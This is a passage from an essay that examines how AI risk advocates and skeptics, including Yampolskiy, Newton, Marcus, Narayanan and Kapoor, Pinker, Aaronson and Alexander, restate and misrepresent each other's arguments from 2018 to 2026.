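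Alexander also shows that some company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, took part in a long discussion of superintelligence and human survival in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert an arms race. Alexander quotes Hedley's recollection, from the *New Yorker*, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?" The story is good evidence that Amodei's concern was not a way to raise money. It is also evidence that money mattered a great deal to Brockman, which is part of what the cynics suspect.

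This evidence is strong against the hype version as Jacobin states it. It is much weaker against the charge of regulatory capture, because a sincere person can still promote rules that favour their own company, and Amodei's beliefs in 2013 don't show how a law would treat his competitors in 2026. It also doesn't answer Ball, who already grants sincerity. Alexander's third reply, that such plots would be very stupid, at least addresses the right question, which is whether the strategy would be profitable.

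David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, also accepts that the insiders believe what they say. He writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) that Coxon's and Hubinger's kind of warning "isn't just marketing hype," but he sees no reason for anyone else to believe it. He argues that practically the entire AI safety community belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. If so, former employees and independent campaigners may share assumptions even when they don't share an employer, and their agreement is weaker evidence than Alexander supposes. This point is relevant, and one could check it by asking where people got their views. But it would not easily explain the results of a survey of more than a thousand researchers who were not chosen for their interest in safety.

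## Close reading: how risk advocates have restated the skeptics' case

Karpf attributes the agreement among risk advocates to the circles they move in, and risk advocates have long explained skeptics in much the same way. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) explains why people are skeptics before collecting their arguments against worrying about AI. He writes that some skeptics are not experts on AI, while others are experts on AI but not on AI safety. He compares relying on the second group to asking a cement specialist where to put the emergency exits. The rest are professional skeptics, have not read the literature, know only the weaker arguments for AI risk, or have careers that depend on AI.

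None of these explanations addresses the skeptics' arguments, and together they disqualify almost everyone who might disagree. Philosophers count as non-experts and machine learning professors as experts in the wrong field, so the only qualified judges are AI safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose the field because they were worried. Yampolskiy does call skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings". He admits he would benefit if his own field flourished, and he suggests that juries of scientists from other fields weigh the evidence. He also had some provocation, since he lists names that skeptics had called his side, including "luddite" and "paranoid".

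### Who counts as a denier

Yampolskiy borrows the language of climate change denial. He defines AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. In principle he reserves the word for people who reject the risks of existing systems, and he accepts that doubt about future superintelligence is only skepticism, because the evidence for future risks is weaker. But he departs from this distinction when he introduces a list of objections about future AI by stressing the need to understand "denialists' mindset".

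Just after describing the deniers, Yampolskiy cites as an example a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, both of which concern future systems. If he meant the panel as an example of deniers, this is a clear straw man. If he meant it as an example of skeptics in general, the passage gives no example of a denier.

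The consensus is also doubtful. He cites open letters and the growth of safety research as evidence for it, yet he also writes that most mainstream AI researchers are skeptical. He answers the objection that most researchers aren't worried by saying that nobody can settle facts by a vote. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard to define a denier as someone who departs from a consensus.

The label is still in use. Mind Matters (2026) criticises the technology executive Louis Rosenberg for writing of "AI denialists", arguing that the word sounds like a moral failing and ensures that the two camps talk past each other.

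### How the two surveys answer the arguments

The 2021 paper lists 35 objections and answers most of them in a sentence or two. Yampolskiy says that he did not try to rebut them all in depth, which is reasonable for a catalogue. But the objection that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic, which is close to the skeptics' central claim, gets no reply, only a reference to a paper on disagreement among experts. He calls another group of arguments too weak to describe and gives only their comic names, such as "Einstein's Cat" and "Emus", which he found in a talk by the web developer Maciej Ceglowski. Readers cannot apply the test to these because Yampolskiy does not say what the arguments are.

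Yampolskiy treats LeCun better, quoting his argument about safeguards at length. He replies that LeCun ignores research supporting instrumental convergence, but LeCun had mentioned that idea in the passage and offered the safeguards as his answer to it. Because the quotation is accurate, this is not a straw man, though the reply doesn't address LeCun's argument.

Two years later, Yampolskiy and a co-author published a longer survey with almost the same title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy 2023). They quote more skeptics and say that they cannot judge "in good faith" whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda. In a footnote, they suggest that Scott Alexander, who is on their side of the dispute, may have misread the economist Daron Acemoglu as arguing that AI can't cause future problems because it causes present ones.

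In other respects the later survey is less fair. It classes people as denialists if they maintain that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks, although someone could weigh the costs and benefits that way after studying all the evidence. It also sorts the arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", so readers see each argument labeled a mistake before they see the argument itself.

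The computer scientist Michael Littman is one of the people discussed under that heading. He said that designing specific safety mechanisms now is like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars", but that raising awareness and exploring possibilities is fine. He was objecting to one kind of work as premature, so the heading is clearly a straw man of his view. The reply below it is more careful. Its first point, that safety researchers have published a great deal, doesn't show that the publications will be useful. Its second point, that AI systems already act in the world and so give engineers something to study, is an answer to his objection, and it has become more persuasive as the systems have improved.

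Both papers also quote Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who argues that doomsday scenarios require a long chain of events and that disaster is averted if any link fails. In 2021 Yampolskiy quoted him as an example of the professional skeptic but did not answer the argument. In 2023 he and Ambartsoumean replied that AI is already harmful, which is true, but Shermer's argument was about an apocalypse.

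A better answer was available in the 2021 paper, which says there are countless routes to a dangerous AI. Suppose that one route needs five steps, each with a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of completing the route is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With four such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%. Real routes probably share some steps, which would usually lower the figure. Shermer could dispute the 60%, but the two sides would then at least be arguing about the same thing.

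The later survey does answer some arguments directly. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, claimed that a machine with absurd goals would be too unstable to become intelligent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a machine can pursue the wrong goal stably, which is the point in dispute. But their most frequent reply is that it is prudent to prepare for the worst. That reply is effective against people who say it is too early to start, but weaker against those who say the danger is very unlikely, because they can ask what the preparations cost.

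### "Fake and it sucks"

In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an article in his newsletter Platformer. He wrote that one camp thinks AI is "fake and sucks" and the other thinks it is "real and dangerous". Newton placed himself in the second camp. As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the technology companies' spending, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice.

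He then wrote that the first camp believes language models cannot become superintelligent, more data and computing power bring diminishing returns, these limits are permanent, and investors will probably never get their money back. He added a "rarely stated" conclusion, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever", and that language models will go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed. He had come to associate this view with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models.

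Marcus replied the next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that this was not his view. He expected human-level AI to arrive, though not soon, and had told Newton so by email before the article came out. He expected language models to survive as one component of larger systems. He also thought language models were already dangerous, because a system that can't tell what is true can still produce propaganda.

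Newton's portrait of Marcus is a plain straw man, though the article also contains the facts needed to correct it. Newton had some grounds for the portrait, since he quoted Marcus as saying that AI was "wildly overhyped" and would "soon flame out". But these remarks don't commit Marcus to the view that AI is fake or that superintelligence may never come. Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", and later reported that Marcus expects powerful AI to come from some other method. He complained that Marcus's arguments are "extremely useful" to people who do think AI is fake, but their use of the arguments doesn't commit Marcus to their view. The number of ChatGPT users also doesn't show whether more data and computing power can turn a language model into a human-level AI.

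The description doesn't fit skeptics in general any better. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley (2024) sorted them into eight groups, plus Marcus, who fitted several. He asked whether each group believed that AI was fake or that it sucked, and answered no for seven of them. His answer was "Kind of" for the eighth, which he called the neo-Luddite wing and which includes the journalist Ed Zitron. Riley says that when he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI. Newton treated a view that some skeptics do hold as typical of skeptics, which makes his argument a weak man.

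Riley is a skeptic and a friend of Marcus, and he gave the answers himself instead of polling anyone. But at least one of the people he classified, the programmer Willison (2024), wrote that his place among the "Technical AI Skeptics" "sounds right to me", the response an accurate restatement should get.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf admitted that anyone who searched his posts would find him saying something like that phrase, probably while laughing at a headline. He objected to Newton's treating the jokes as the argument. In his more serious writing, he says that a technology can do harm because it works or because it doesn't. His example of the second kind is ShotSpotter, a system for locating gunfire that police departments spent millions on. Its error rate was too high to rely on, and he says that the departments wasted money and harassed innocent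 people as a result. Karpf and Marcus both believe that AI is dangerous partly because it is unreliable, a view that fits neither of Newton's two camps.

In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus unfairly calls Newton a fan boy who cheers for the optimists. But Newton argued in his article that AI could do great harm, and he agreed with Marcus that it needs a dedicated regulator. Marcus partly corrects his description later in the piece by calling Newton's concern about superintelligence legitimate.

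### When a forecast fails

Newton had a better point about Marcus's record. Marcus had mocked GPT-2 for its arithmetic and GPT-3 for its absurd solutions to everyday problems, and GPT-4 later got his prompts right. Critics often cite such episodes, and this represents skeptics fairly if the critic quotes what the skeptic predicted and reports correctly what happened, though skeptics sometimes call it caricature. Marcus said that AI would soon flame out, so a critic who points out that it has not, two years later, is answering a claim he made. Marcus admits that he was wrong about Winograd schemas, puzzles in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Machines solved them sooner than he had expected.

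A critic has to identify the forecast correctly. Marcus says that his prompts were examples of general weaknesses, and that developers may since have trained their models on the published examples. If so, a model could pass the old test and still have the weakness. New problems of the same kind can test for this. Marcus wrote in December 2024 that none of the weaknesses he and Ernest Davis had described in 2020, including mathematical reasoning, had been "remotely robustly solved". AI's progress in mathematics since then makes that statement a poor guide to what the models can do now.

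Some of his other forecasts are harder to refute. He told Newton that if generative AI did improve, the reason would probably be something "beyond more data and compute". Developers usually change several things at once, so he could explain almost any improvement this way. Critics could fairly ask him which result, achieved by which method, would change his mind.

A critic who cites a failed forecast to dismiss claims that never depended on it is attacking a weak man. Even if Marcus was wrong about when the industry would flame out, AI can still spread propaganda, and his error doesn't count against skeptics who made no such prediction. A run of failed forecasts is a good reason to trust the same person's next one less, but the successful ones have to count too. Marcus says that he warned in 2022 of deaths connected with chatbots, and that these began the following year.

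The same rule applies to criticism of risk advocates. Karpf recalls that in 2016 Hinton wanted people to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to replace them within five years. This counts against Hinton's sense of timing, but concluding from it that the case for existential risk has failed would be a weak man argument.

### What "normal" means

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the clearest example of skeptics who do not rely on AI remaining weak. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, says near the beginning that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", because electricity and the internet are normal technologies too.

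Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and firms and laws change to make the most of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They also think that people can keep advanced AI under control without scientific breakthroughs. That makes them skeptics about existential risk, though they tell readers not to take them for "AI skeptics", by which they mean people who doubt that AI matters.

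Some readers nevertheless took the essay to mean that AI would change little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that "normal" doesn't mean "mundane or predictable". They were puzzled that interest in the essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people, since their thesis does not predict that progress will stall. These new admirers misunderstood the thesis but were not trying to refute it, so they were not attacking a straw man.

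The authors accept part of the blame. They say they could have been more explicit and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. When asked about 2027, they also say it will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". That forecast covers only two years, but a hasty listener could take it for the whole thesis. Careful readers have avoided the mistake. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, told his readers that the authors "did not claim" AI was boring or unimportant.

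The critics who tried to refute the essay made subtler errors. One reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, came from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The reply lists six of the essay's theses and quotes it at length, which lets readers check the summary. But it then describes the essay's world as one where people are "so scared of small inaccuracies" that technology takes decades to spread. This is a straw man. Narayanan and Kapoor had applied the safety argument to highly consequential tasks, and their example was a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Elsewhere they attributed slow adoption to habits and the slow pace of organisations. The reply's counterexample, a chatbot that its owners put back online soon after it had called itself "MechaHitler", is weak evidence about hospitals.

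The same reply argues more convincingly that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which does involve consequential tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also point out that many other medical uses are mundane, such as transcribing notes. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by recording what doctors use AI for and how often.

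The two teams also misunderstood each other about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay that AI would not forecast events such as elections much better than trained people with simple tools. Alexander, who co-wrote the reply, objected that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools and training as part of human ability, so he had not answered their claim. They then caricatured his objection by asking whether he thought they were suggesting that a time traveller from the ancient savanna could predict elections. Still, they called his reply a good-faith effort, and the two teams later wrote a joint article.

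In September, the blogger theahura (2026) argued in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole debate comes down to whether AI will acquire the full range of human abilities. This misdescribes Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, which expects people to move to new tasks even if machines eventually perform all of today's. But two months earlier, in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) had said that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI starting to improve its own design. In 2025 he and Kapoor had said that their thesis applied even then, though they granted in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. Capability therefore matters more to their view than the essay suggests, and theahura is partly right. Narayanan also said in the talk that the jobs of the future would be "radically different", so he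 was not predicting that AI will change little.

### Industry money and the backlash

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, some risk advocates who had been accused of a corporate plot made the same accusation against their accusers. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism, a charitable movement with close links to AI safety, a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or argued that existing liability law could take the place of regulation. Posts using each of the nine lines increased sharply after the resignation.

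Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working on its behalf. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, co-founded by Marc Andreessen, which also funds some of the political advocacy. This is good evidence that people with a financial interest helped to spread the backlash, but weaker evidence that they coordinated, because people who read the same news often post at the same time. Evidence of shared drafts or payments for posts would be more convincing. Johnston also chose the accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so his figures cannot show what share of skeptics have ties to the industry. He names several prominent critics with no known ties, and he grants that many groups warning about AI are well funded too.

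Knowing who pays the skeptics doesn't help anyone decide whether they are right. For example, a risk advocate can reply to the argument about liability law that courts award damages after the harm is done, and that after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. That reply is equally good against a paid lobbyist and an unpaid professor. Similarly, calling risk advocates a doomer cult is not an argument, whether or not the speaker is paid.

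Johnston's article contains no straw man of the skeptics' case, because he asks who is spreading the attacks and does not claim to refute them. A risk advocate who cited it as a reason to ignore skeptics would be attributing a motive to them and treating one group as the whole side. Three days after it appeared, Sinha (2026) argued in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the panic over rogue machines and the hype about AI both rest on broken metaphors, which lawmakers need to discard to regulate technology well. Marcus wants a global treaty on AI. The lobbyists in Johnston's account are campaigning against regulation, so their funding can hardly explain Sinha's view or Marcus's.

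## One dispute followed from 2018 to 2026: Steven Pinker and his critics

Steven Pinker has been arguing with risk advocates since 2018, whereas LeCun and Russell argued in a single Facebook thread and Newton and Marcus for a few days. Each side has therefore had eight years to notice a bad paraphrase and withdraw it. Pinker also admires both of his main opponents, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and in 2022 all three were discussing AI in the same group of emails. These conditions were unusually good, so if repeated contact leads people to correct straw men, it should have done so here.

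### *Enlightenment Now* and its quotations

Pinker was skeptical of AI catastrophes in the chapter "Existential Threats" of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his defence of reason, science and progress. Aaronson gave the book a lot of praise in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. He had met Pinker while Pinker was writing it, and the worst factual error he reported finding was the misspelling of his own name in the preface.

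Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, criticized that chapter far more harshly. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter* complains mainly that Pinker took at least two quotations from other scholars "completely" out of context, and that he spent much of the chapter attacking "a small village of straw men", including a distorted version of the argument about superintelligent machines with the wrong values.

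Only the second complaint is about straw men. Pinker used the quotations to support his own case, so if Torres is right, Pinker misrepresented scholars he was not trying to refute. That is bad scholarship and can mislead readers about who agrees with whom, but it is not an attack on a weaker version of anyone's argument.

The second part of the critique contains a complaint of each kind. Pinker had suggested that people who write about technological risk neglect the psychological effects of constant talk of doom, and Torres listed writers who had considered them at length. The list is a fair correction if Pinker meant that hardly anyone had considered them, but it doesn't settle the matter if he meant only that most had not. Torres also traced a quotation about frightened Australian children, a quarter of whom supposedly believe the world will end before they grow up. Pinker took it from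 a website, which relied on a paper, which relied on a report. A statistic passed along this way deserves suspicion, but this one has nothing to do with what risk advocates believe.

Torres also attacked the book in *Salon*, and ended by urging readers to look for further errors that were "perhaps intentionally concealed". The biologist Jerry Coyne published Pinker's reply on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), and said in his introduction that Torres seemed "to have it in for the New Atheists". Torres and Coyne had now each suggested a motive for the other side's conduct, which could not show whether a quotation was accurate. One reader, who thought the chapter extremely bad, wished that someone had sent Pinker a short, temperate list of the worst mistakes, starting with how he had described Russell's views.

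### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

The 2022 exchange was much friendlier. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response, and Pinker's reply. Pinker's essay began with Alexander and Marcus's argument over whether larger language models would stop making the silly mistakes that Marcus and Ernest Davis had found GPT-3 making.

Pinker thought the idea of "artificial general intelligence" was meaningless. He found most definitions either circular or mystical, "a kind of omniscient, omnipotent, and clairvoyant power to solve any problem". He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On that definition there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and a machine that drives well need not be good at looking after a baby. He expected "better and better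 gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition either, so he offered an example. Imagine an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would get through Einstein's next year of thought in about nine hours and reach special relativity. The following decade, which ended in general relativity, would take it less than four days. Aaronson then imagined thousands of such minds working together, and said that most people would call them superintelligent. They would not be omniscient, however. Aaronson noted that they would have trouble manipulating the physical world, wouldn't pursue arbitrary goals, and would have to wait what felt to them like a very long time for human physicists to run their experiments.

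Pinker answered that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", since his ideas about quantum physics and world government were not obviously super. He also argued that thinking a thousand times faster is of little use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If the number doubles with each unit of complexity, a searcher who is a thousand times faster can handle theories only about ten units more complex, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This is true of a searcher who tries every theory, but Aaronson had assumed a machine that had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and was also faster. He rightly called Pinker's reply a "switcheroo". It was a plain straw man, because Pinker removed the talent from the example and argued only against the speed.

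Pinker's next objection was better. He argued that faster thinking would not speed up science proportionally, because experiments would still take just as long. If half the time needed for a discovery is spent on laboratory work, thinking a thousand times faster roughly halves the total. But Aaronson had already conceded that his machines would have to wait for experiments, and they could outclass every human physicist even if science as a whole only doubled its pace.

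They also addressed different points about the pandemic. Aaronson had compared attitudes to AI with attitudes to COVID in February and March 2020, and observed that a single argument or example can move a reasonable person from calm to alarm. He granted that calm is often the better policy for outsiders. Pinker complained about an analogy between exponential growth in infections and exponential growth in intelligence. Aaronson had mentioned exponential growth, but mainly as something people extrapolate from, and his point was about how they react.

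At the end of his answer, Pinker turned from Aaronson to people he did not name. He wrote that a woolly idea of intelligence encourages them to imagine a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination", or an AI with some "preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer. Aaronson had said neither thing. Pinker had already heard Russell outline instrumental convergence, an argument that requires no such lust, in a podcast debate. Later critics often cite Pinker's sentence, and it is the clearest sign that the debate had not changed how he described the other side.

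### What Pinker meant by "incoherent"

The second round, a month later, went better. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson relayed a question from the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker has defended the statistic *g*, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Constantin asked why one couldn't extend *g* well beyond the human maximum, though "not to godlike infinity".

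Pinker replied that *g* measures differences among people and is irrelevant to machines. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but this correlation explains nothing about how bodies work, and nobody could design a "superathlete" by extrapolating the score. He then explained that by calling superintelligence "incoherent" he didn't mean the word was meaningless. Anyone can define Superman's powers and would recognise them on sight, but no single physiology called "superpower" exists.

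Aaronson said this was a big departure from what he had understood. He had thought Pinker was denying that anyone could recognise a superintelligence. The mistake was understandable, because Pinker had in June called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. Aaronson corrected it as soon as he saw the explanation. He then asked whether Pinker thought machines would take thousands of years to surpass people at everything important, or might do so this century but still be mere tools.

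Pinker said it was foolish to declare what a technology will never do, and equally foolish to extrapolate without counting costs, as people did in the 1960s when they predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners. He admitted he would have expected AI to surpass human drivers years earlier. Aaronson thought much of this depended on the timescale. A nineteenth-century skeptic could have said that a device for talking to friends, playing music and doing difficult sums was far too hard to build, and would have been right for a century.

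Aaronson also admitted a mistake in the comments, which New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces. He said he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution" and had once thought the idea that enough computing power would bring human-level AI was one of the stupidest theses he had ever heard. By then, each man had admitted a forecasting error that supported the other's position.

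### The 2023 statement

Pinker's next statement, from an email discussion with the writer Richard Hanania, was much harsher. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes him as saying that discussions of existential threats from AI "are unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI," and other sources of knowledge. He said people in these discussions start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another until they are far beyond anything plausible. He called this an occupational hazard of belonging to a community "that distinguishes itself by raw brainpower".

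Shermer makes the same objection to long chains of reasoning, and it is legitimate. But in this passage Pinker doesn't name a step, so nobody can check whether a particular risk advocate relies on it. His remark about brainpower explains why people might reason badly, but it doesn't show that they have. He also cites the hope of filling the galaxy with supercomputers that host trillions of minds. Some effective altruists take that idea seriously, but someone can fear an AI disaster without accepting it, so using it against the whole community is a weak man.

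Pinker had recently debated Aaronson, whose views don't fit this description. Aaronson had written that nobody knew how hard superintelligence would be to build, and that one could consistently think it was millennia away. A reader commenting on Hanania's page made the same point, writing that Yudkowsky is close to certain of catastrophe but Aaronson puts the risk at something like 5–10%.

### A duel declined

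On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, writing that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He compared himself to a duellist who fires into the ground.

Pinker called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complex issue to two options, reward clever put-downs and bring out the psychology of dominance, and that their results depend on who happens to be in the audience. Alexander had called him a veteran of dozens of debates, but Pinker said he had done only one of this kind, in which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. He also thought people should bet on predictions they can verify, not on who persuades an audience. Alexander and Marcus had made such bets in 2022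 about what AI would be able to do by 2030, and Aaronson was struck that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October that he agreed with Pinker about debates. He said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and wanted to read it back to him on a stage, not to find the truth.

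### Attacking an idea and attacking its holders

Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence and denied calling Alexander names. He stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips, but said that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person."

Pinker is right that calling a scenario "preposterous" is different from calling a person "paranoid". He had kept to that distinction in 2022, when he called the geopolitical ideas of Einstein and Bertrand Russell impracticable but insisted that both men were brilliant. Using the two words interchangeably, as Alexander's challenge nearly does, makes Pinker sound more insulting than he was.

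But Pinker has not always kept to the distinction. He was criticising people in 2023 when he said that a whole community had a "bad epistemic habit" because it prided itself on brainpower. He also told Alexander that he had never "publicly disagreed" with him, although in his 2022 essay he named Alexander and said he doubted that Alexander was right about larger models.

Alexander's longer list of accusations is harder to judge. He wrote that Pinker's main contributions had been "to say, or to boost other people saying," that risk advocates are afraid because they are male, that they live unconventional lives, and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room. Sharing an article doesn't commit anyone to every sentence in it, but it is reasonable to ask whether someone who keeps sharing personal attacks without objecting agrees with them. Pinker's line about an alpha-male lust for domination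 doesn't support the charge about men, because he was describing what people imagine a machine would want, not why they are afraid. Whether the charge is fair depends on what he shared and what he wrote when sharing it.

Alexander said in his reply that he would move on from the arguments to "directly impugning your honor".

### Omniscience and continued improvement

Pinker argued first, of four arguments in his letter, that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to AI, and then to a superintelligence "consisting of perfect omniscience". He objected that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

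Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will surpass people. "My argument requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this," he wrote. An AI can surpass people without knowing everything, so the claim about perfect omniscience is a plain straw man of Alexander's argument. It also misrepresents Aaronson, whose example Pinker had read four years earlier.

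The other half of Pinker's description is fair, because Alexander treats intelligence as a quantity that varies across species and machines. He cites studies that found a general factor of ability in rats, primates and other animals, and he says that the AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training. Pinker's pentathlon comparison is a reply to this, since abilities can rise together without having one cause. Researchers could test whether the abilities share a cause by training a model on one skill and measuring how much unrelated skills improve.

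Alexander's argument also needs slightly more than he admits, because steady improvement does not guarantee that a machine will pass any particular level. If each generation halves its distance from a score of 100, the scores might run 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, and would never reach a human score of 110. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability. That is a reasonable answer, and a skeptic who disagrees has to say where the ceiling is and why. Even so, his argument establishes only that AI will become more intelligent than people. The further claim that AI may kill people depends on its goals and on whether people can stop it, which Alexander doesn't address in his sentence about GPT-9.

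### Alexander's account of Pinker's forecasts

Alexander also accused Pinker of believing at every stage that it was "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already". He cited remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023.

In 2022 Pinker asked whether each larger GPT model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". The doubt was mistaken. GPT-4 could solve the simple problem about adding one trophy to two that earlier models had failed, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in mathematics. Alexander's paraphrase, that Pinker "guessed that it wouldn't", omits the "perhaps" but is close enough.

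The 2023 remark comes from a Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT replace human writers?* Alexander quotes Pinker's statement, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and answers with a chart of AI's progress since then. The chart is relevant because Pinker made a claim about the rate of improvement, but doubting that something will improve exponentially is different from doubting that it will improve at all.

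Alexander's general accusation is therefore a straw man, although two of his examples are fair. Pinker had predicted "better and better gadgets" in the same 2022 essay, and admitted that large neural networks had already refuted his intuitions. He also wrote that even a model without the blunders would not be approaching general intelligence. That protects his main thesis from the failed forecast, but a critic could fairly ask what would count against the thesis.

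### Pinker's long answer

Pinker (2026) replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. He opens by quoting a passage from *AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander co-wrote, instead of starting with paperclips as he had before. In the passage, an AI releases biological weapons and then uses drones to kill the survivors. This is an improvement, because Alexander put his name to the scenario, and Pinker correctly says that the passage comes from the "race" ending. He also reports that Alexander has estimated the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

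Pinker then makes a mistake about the date. He says that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but adds that 2027, then about six weeks away, is the authors' "modal (most likely) year". A reader would naturally conclude that they thought the world was most likely to end in 2027. But the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, and the year in the title refers to the arrival of extremely capable AI. He does mention that the authors' median dates were later.

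The table sets out the main attributions in order.

| Date | Attribution | The record | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Pinker: writers on technological risk neglect the effects of doom talk on the mind | Several had discussed them | Torres listed examples |
| 2019 | Torres: Pinker may have concealed errors on purpose | Torres had evidence about quotations, not intentions | Coyne questioned Torres's motives in return |
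| June 2022 | Pinker: a faster Einstein would still face a hopeless search | Aaronson had assumed Einstein's talent for shortcuts | Aaronson objected in the first comment |
| June 2022 | Aaronson: Pinker thinks nobody could recognise a superintelligence | Pinker had called general intelligence "meaningless" | Pinker explained in July, and Aaronson accepted the explanation |
| March 2023 | Pinker: the community relies on chains of dubious assumptions | Aaronson had stressed how little anyone knew | Pinker made a similar charge in 2026 |
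| September 2026 | Alexander: Pinker calls risk advocates paranoid and preposterous | Pinker applied "preposterous" to scenarios, but had criticised the community in 2023 | Pinker apologised for any offence and denied the name-calling |
| September 2026 | Pinker: doom scenarios assume perfect omniscience | Aaronson had listed the limits of his machines | Alexander said he needed only continued improvement |
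| October 2026 | Alexander: Pinker kept denying that AI would improve | Pinker had expected "better and better gadgets" | Pinker opened his answer with Alexander's own forecasts |

Corrections came fastest when one man had misread the other's own position and could ask him what he meant. Pinker's claims about omniscience and the desire to dominate lasted longer, perhaps because they were about a group rather than one person. Aaronson could say that he didn't believe in an all-knowing machine, but Pinker could go on thinking that other people did. Four days after the long answer, Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced a podcast episode with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. The wording is the programme's, not Pinker's, but Russell had tried to get away from the same question in 2019.

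Pinker may also have had less repeated contact with his critics than it appears. Torres, Aaronson and Alexander each argued with him separately, and a correction from one doesn't oblige him to change his opinion of another. He and Alexander addressed each other at length only in 2026, when Alexander was already angry.

### Do they agree after all?

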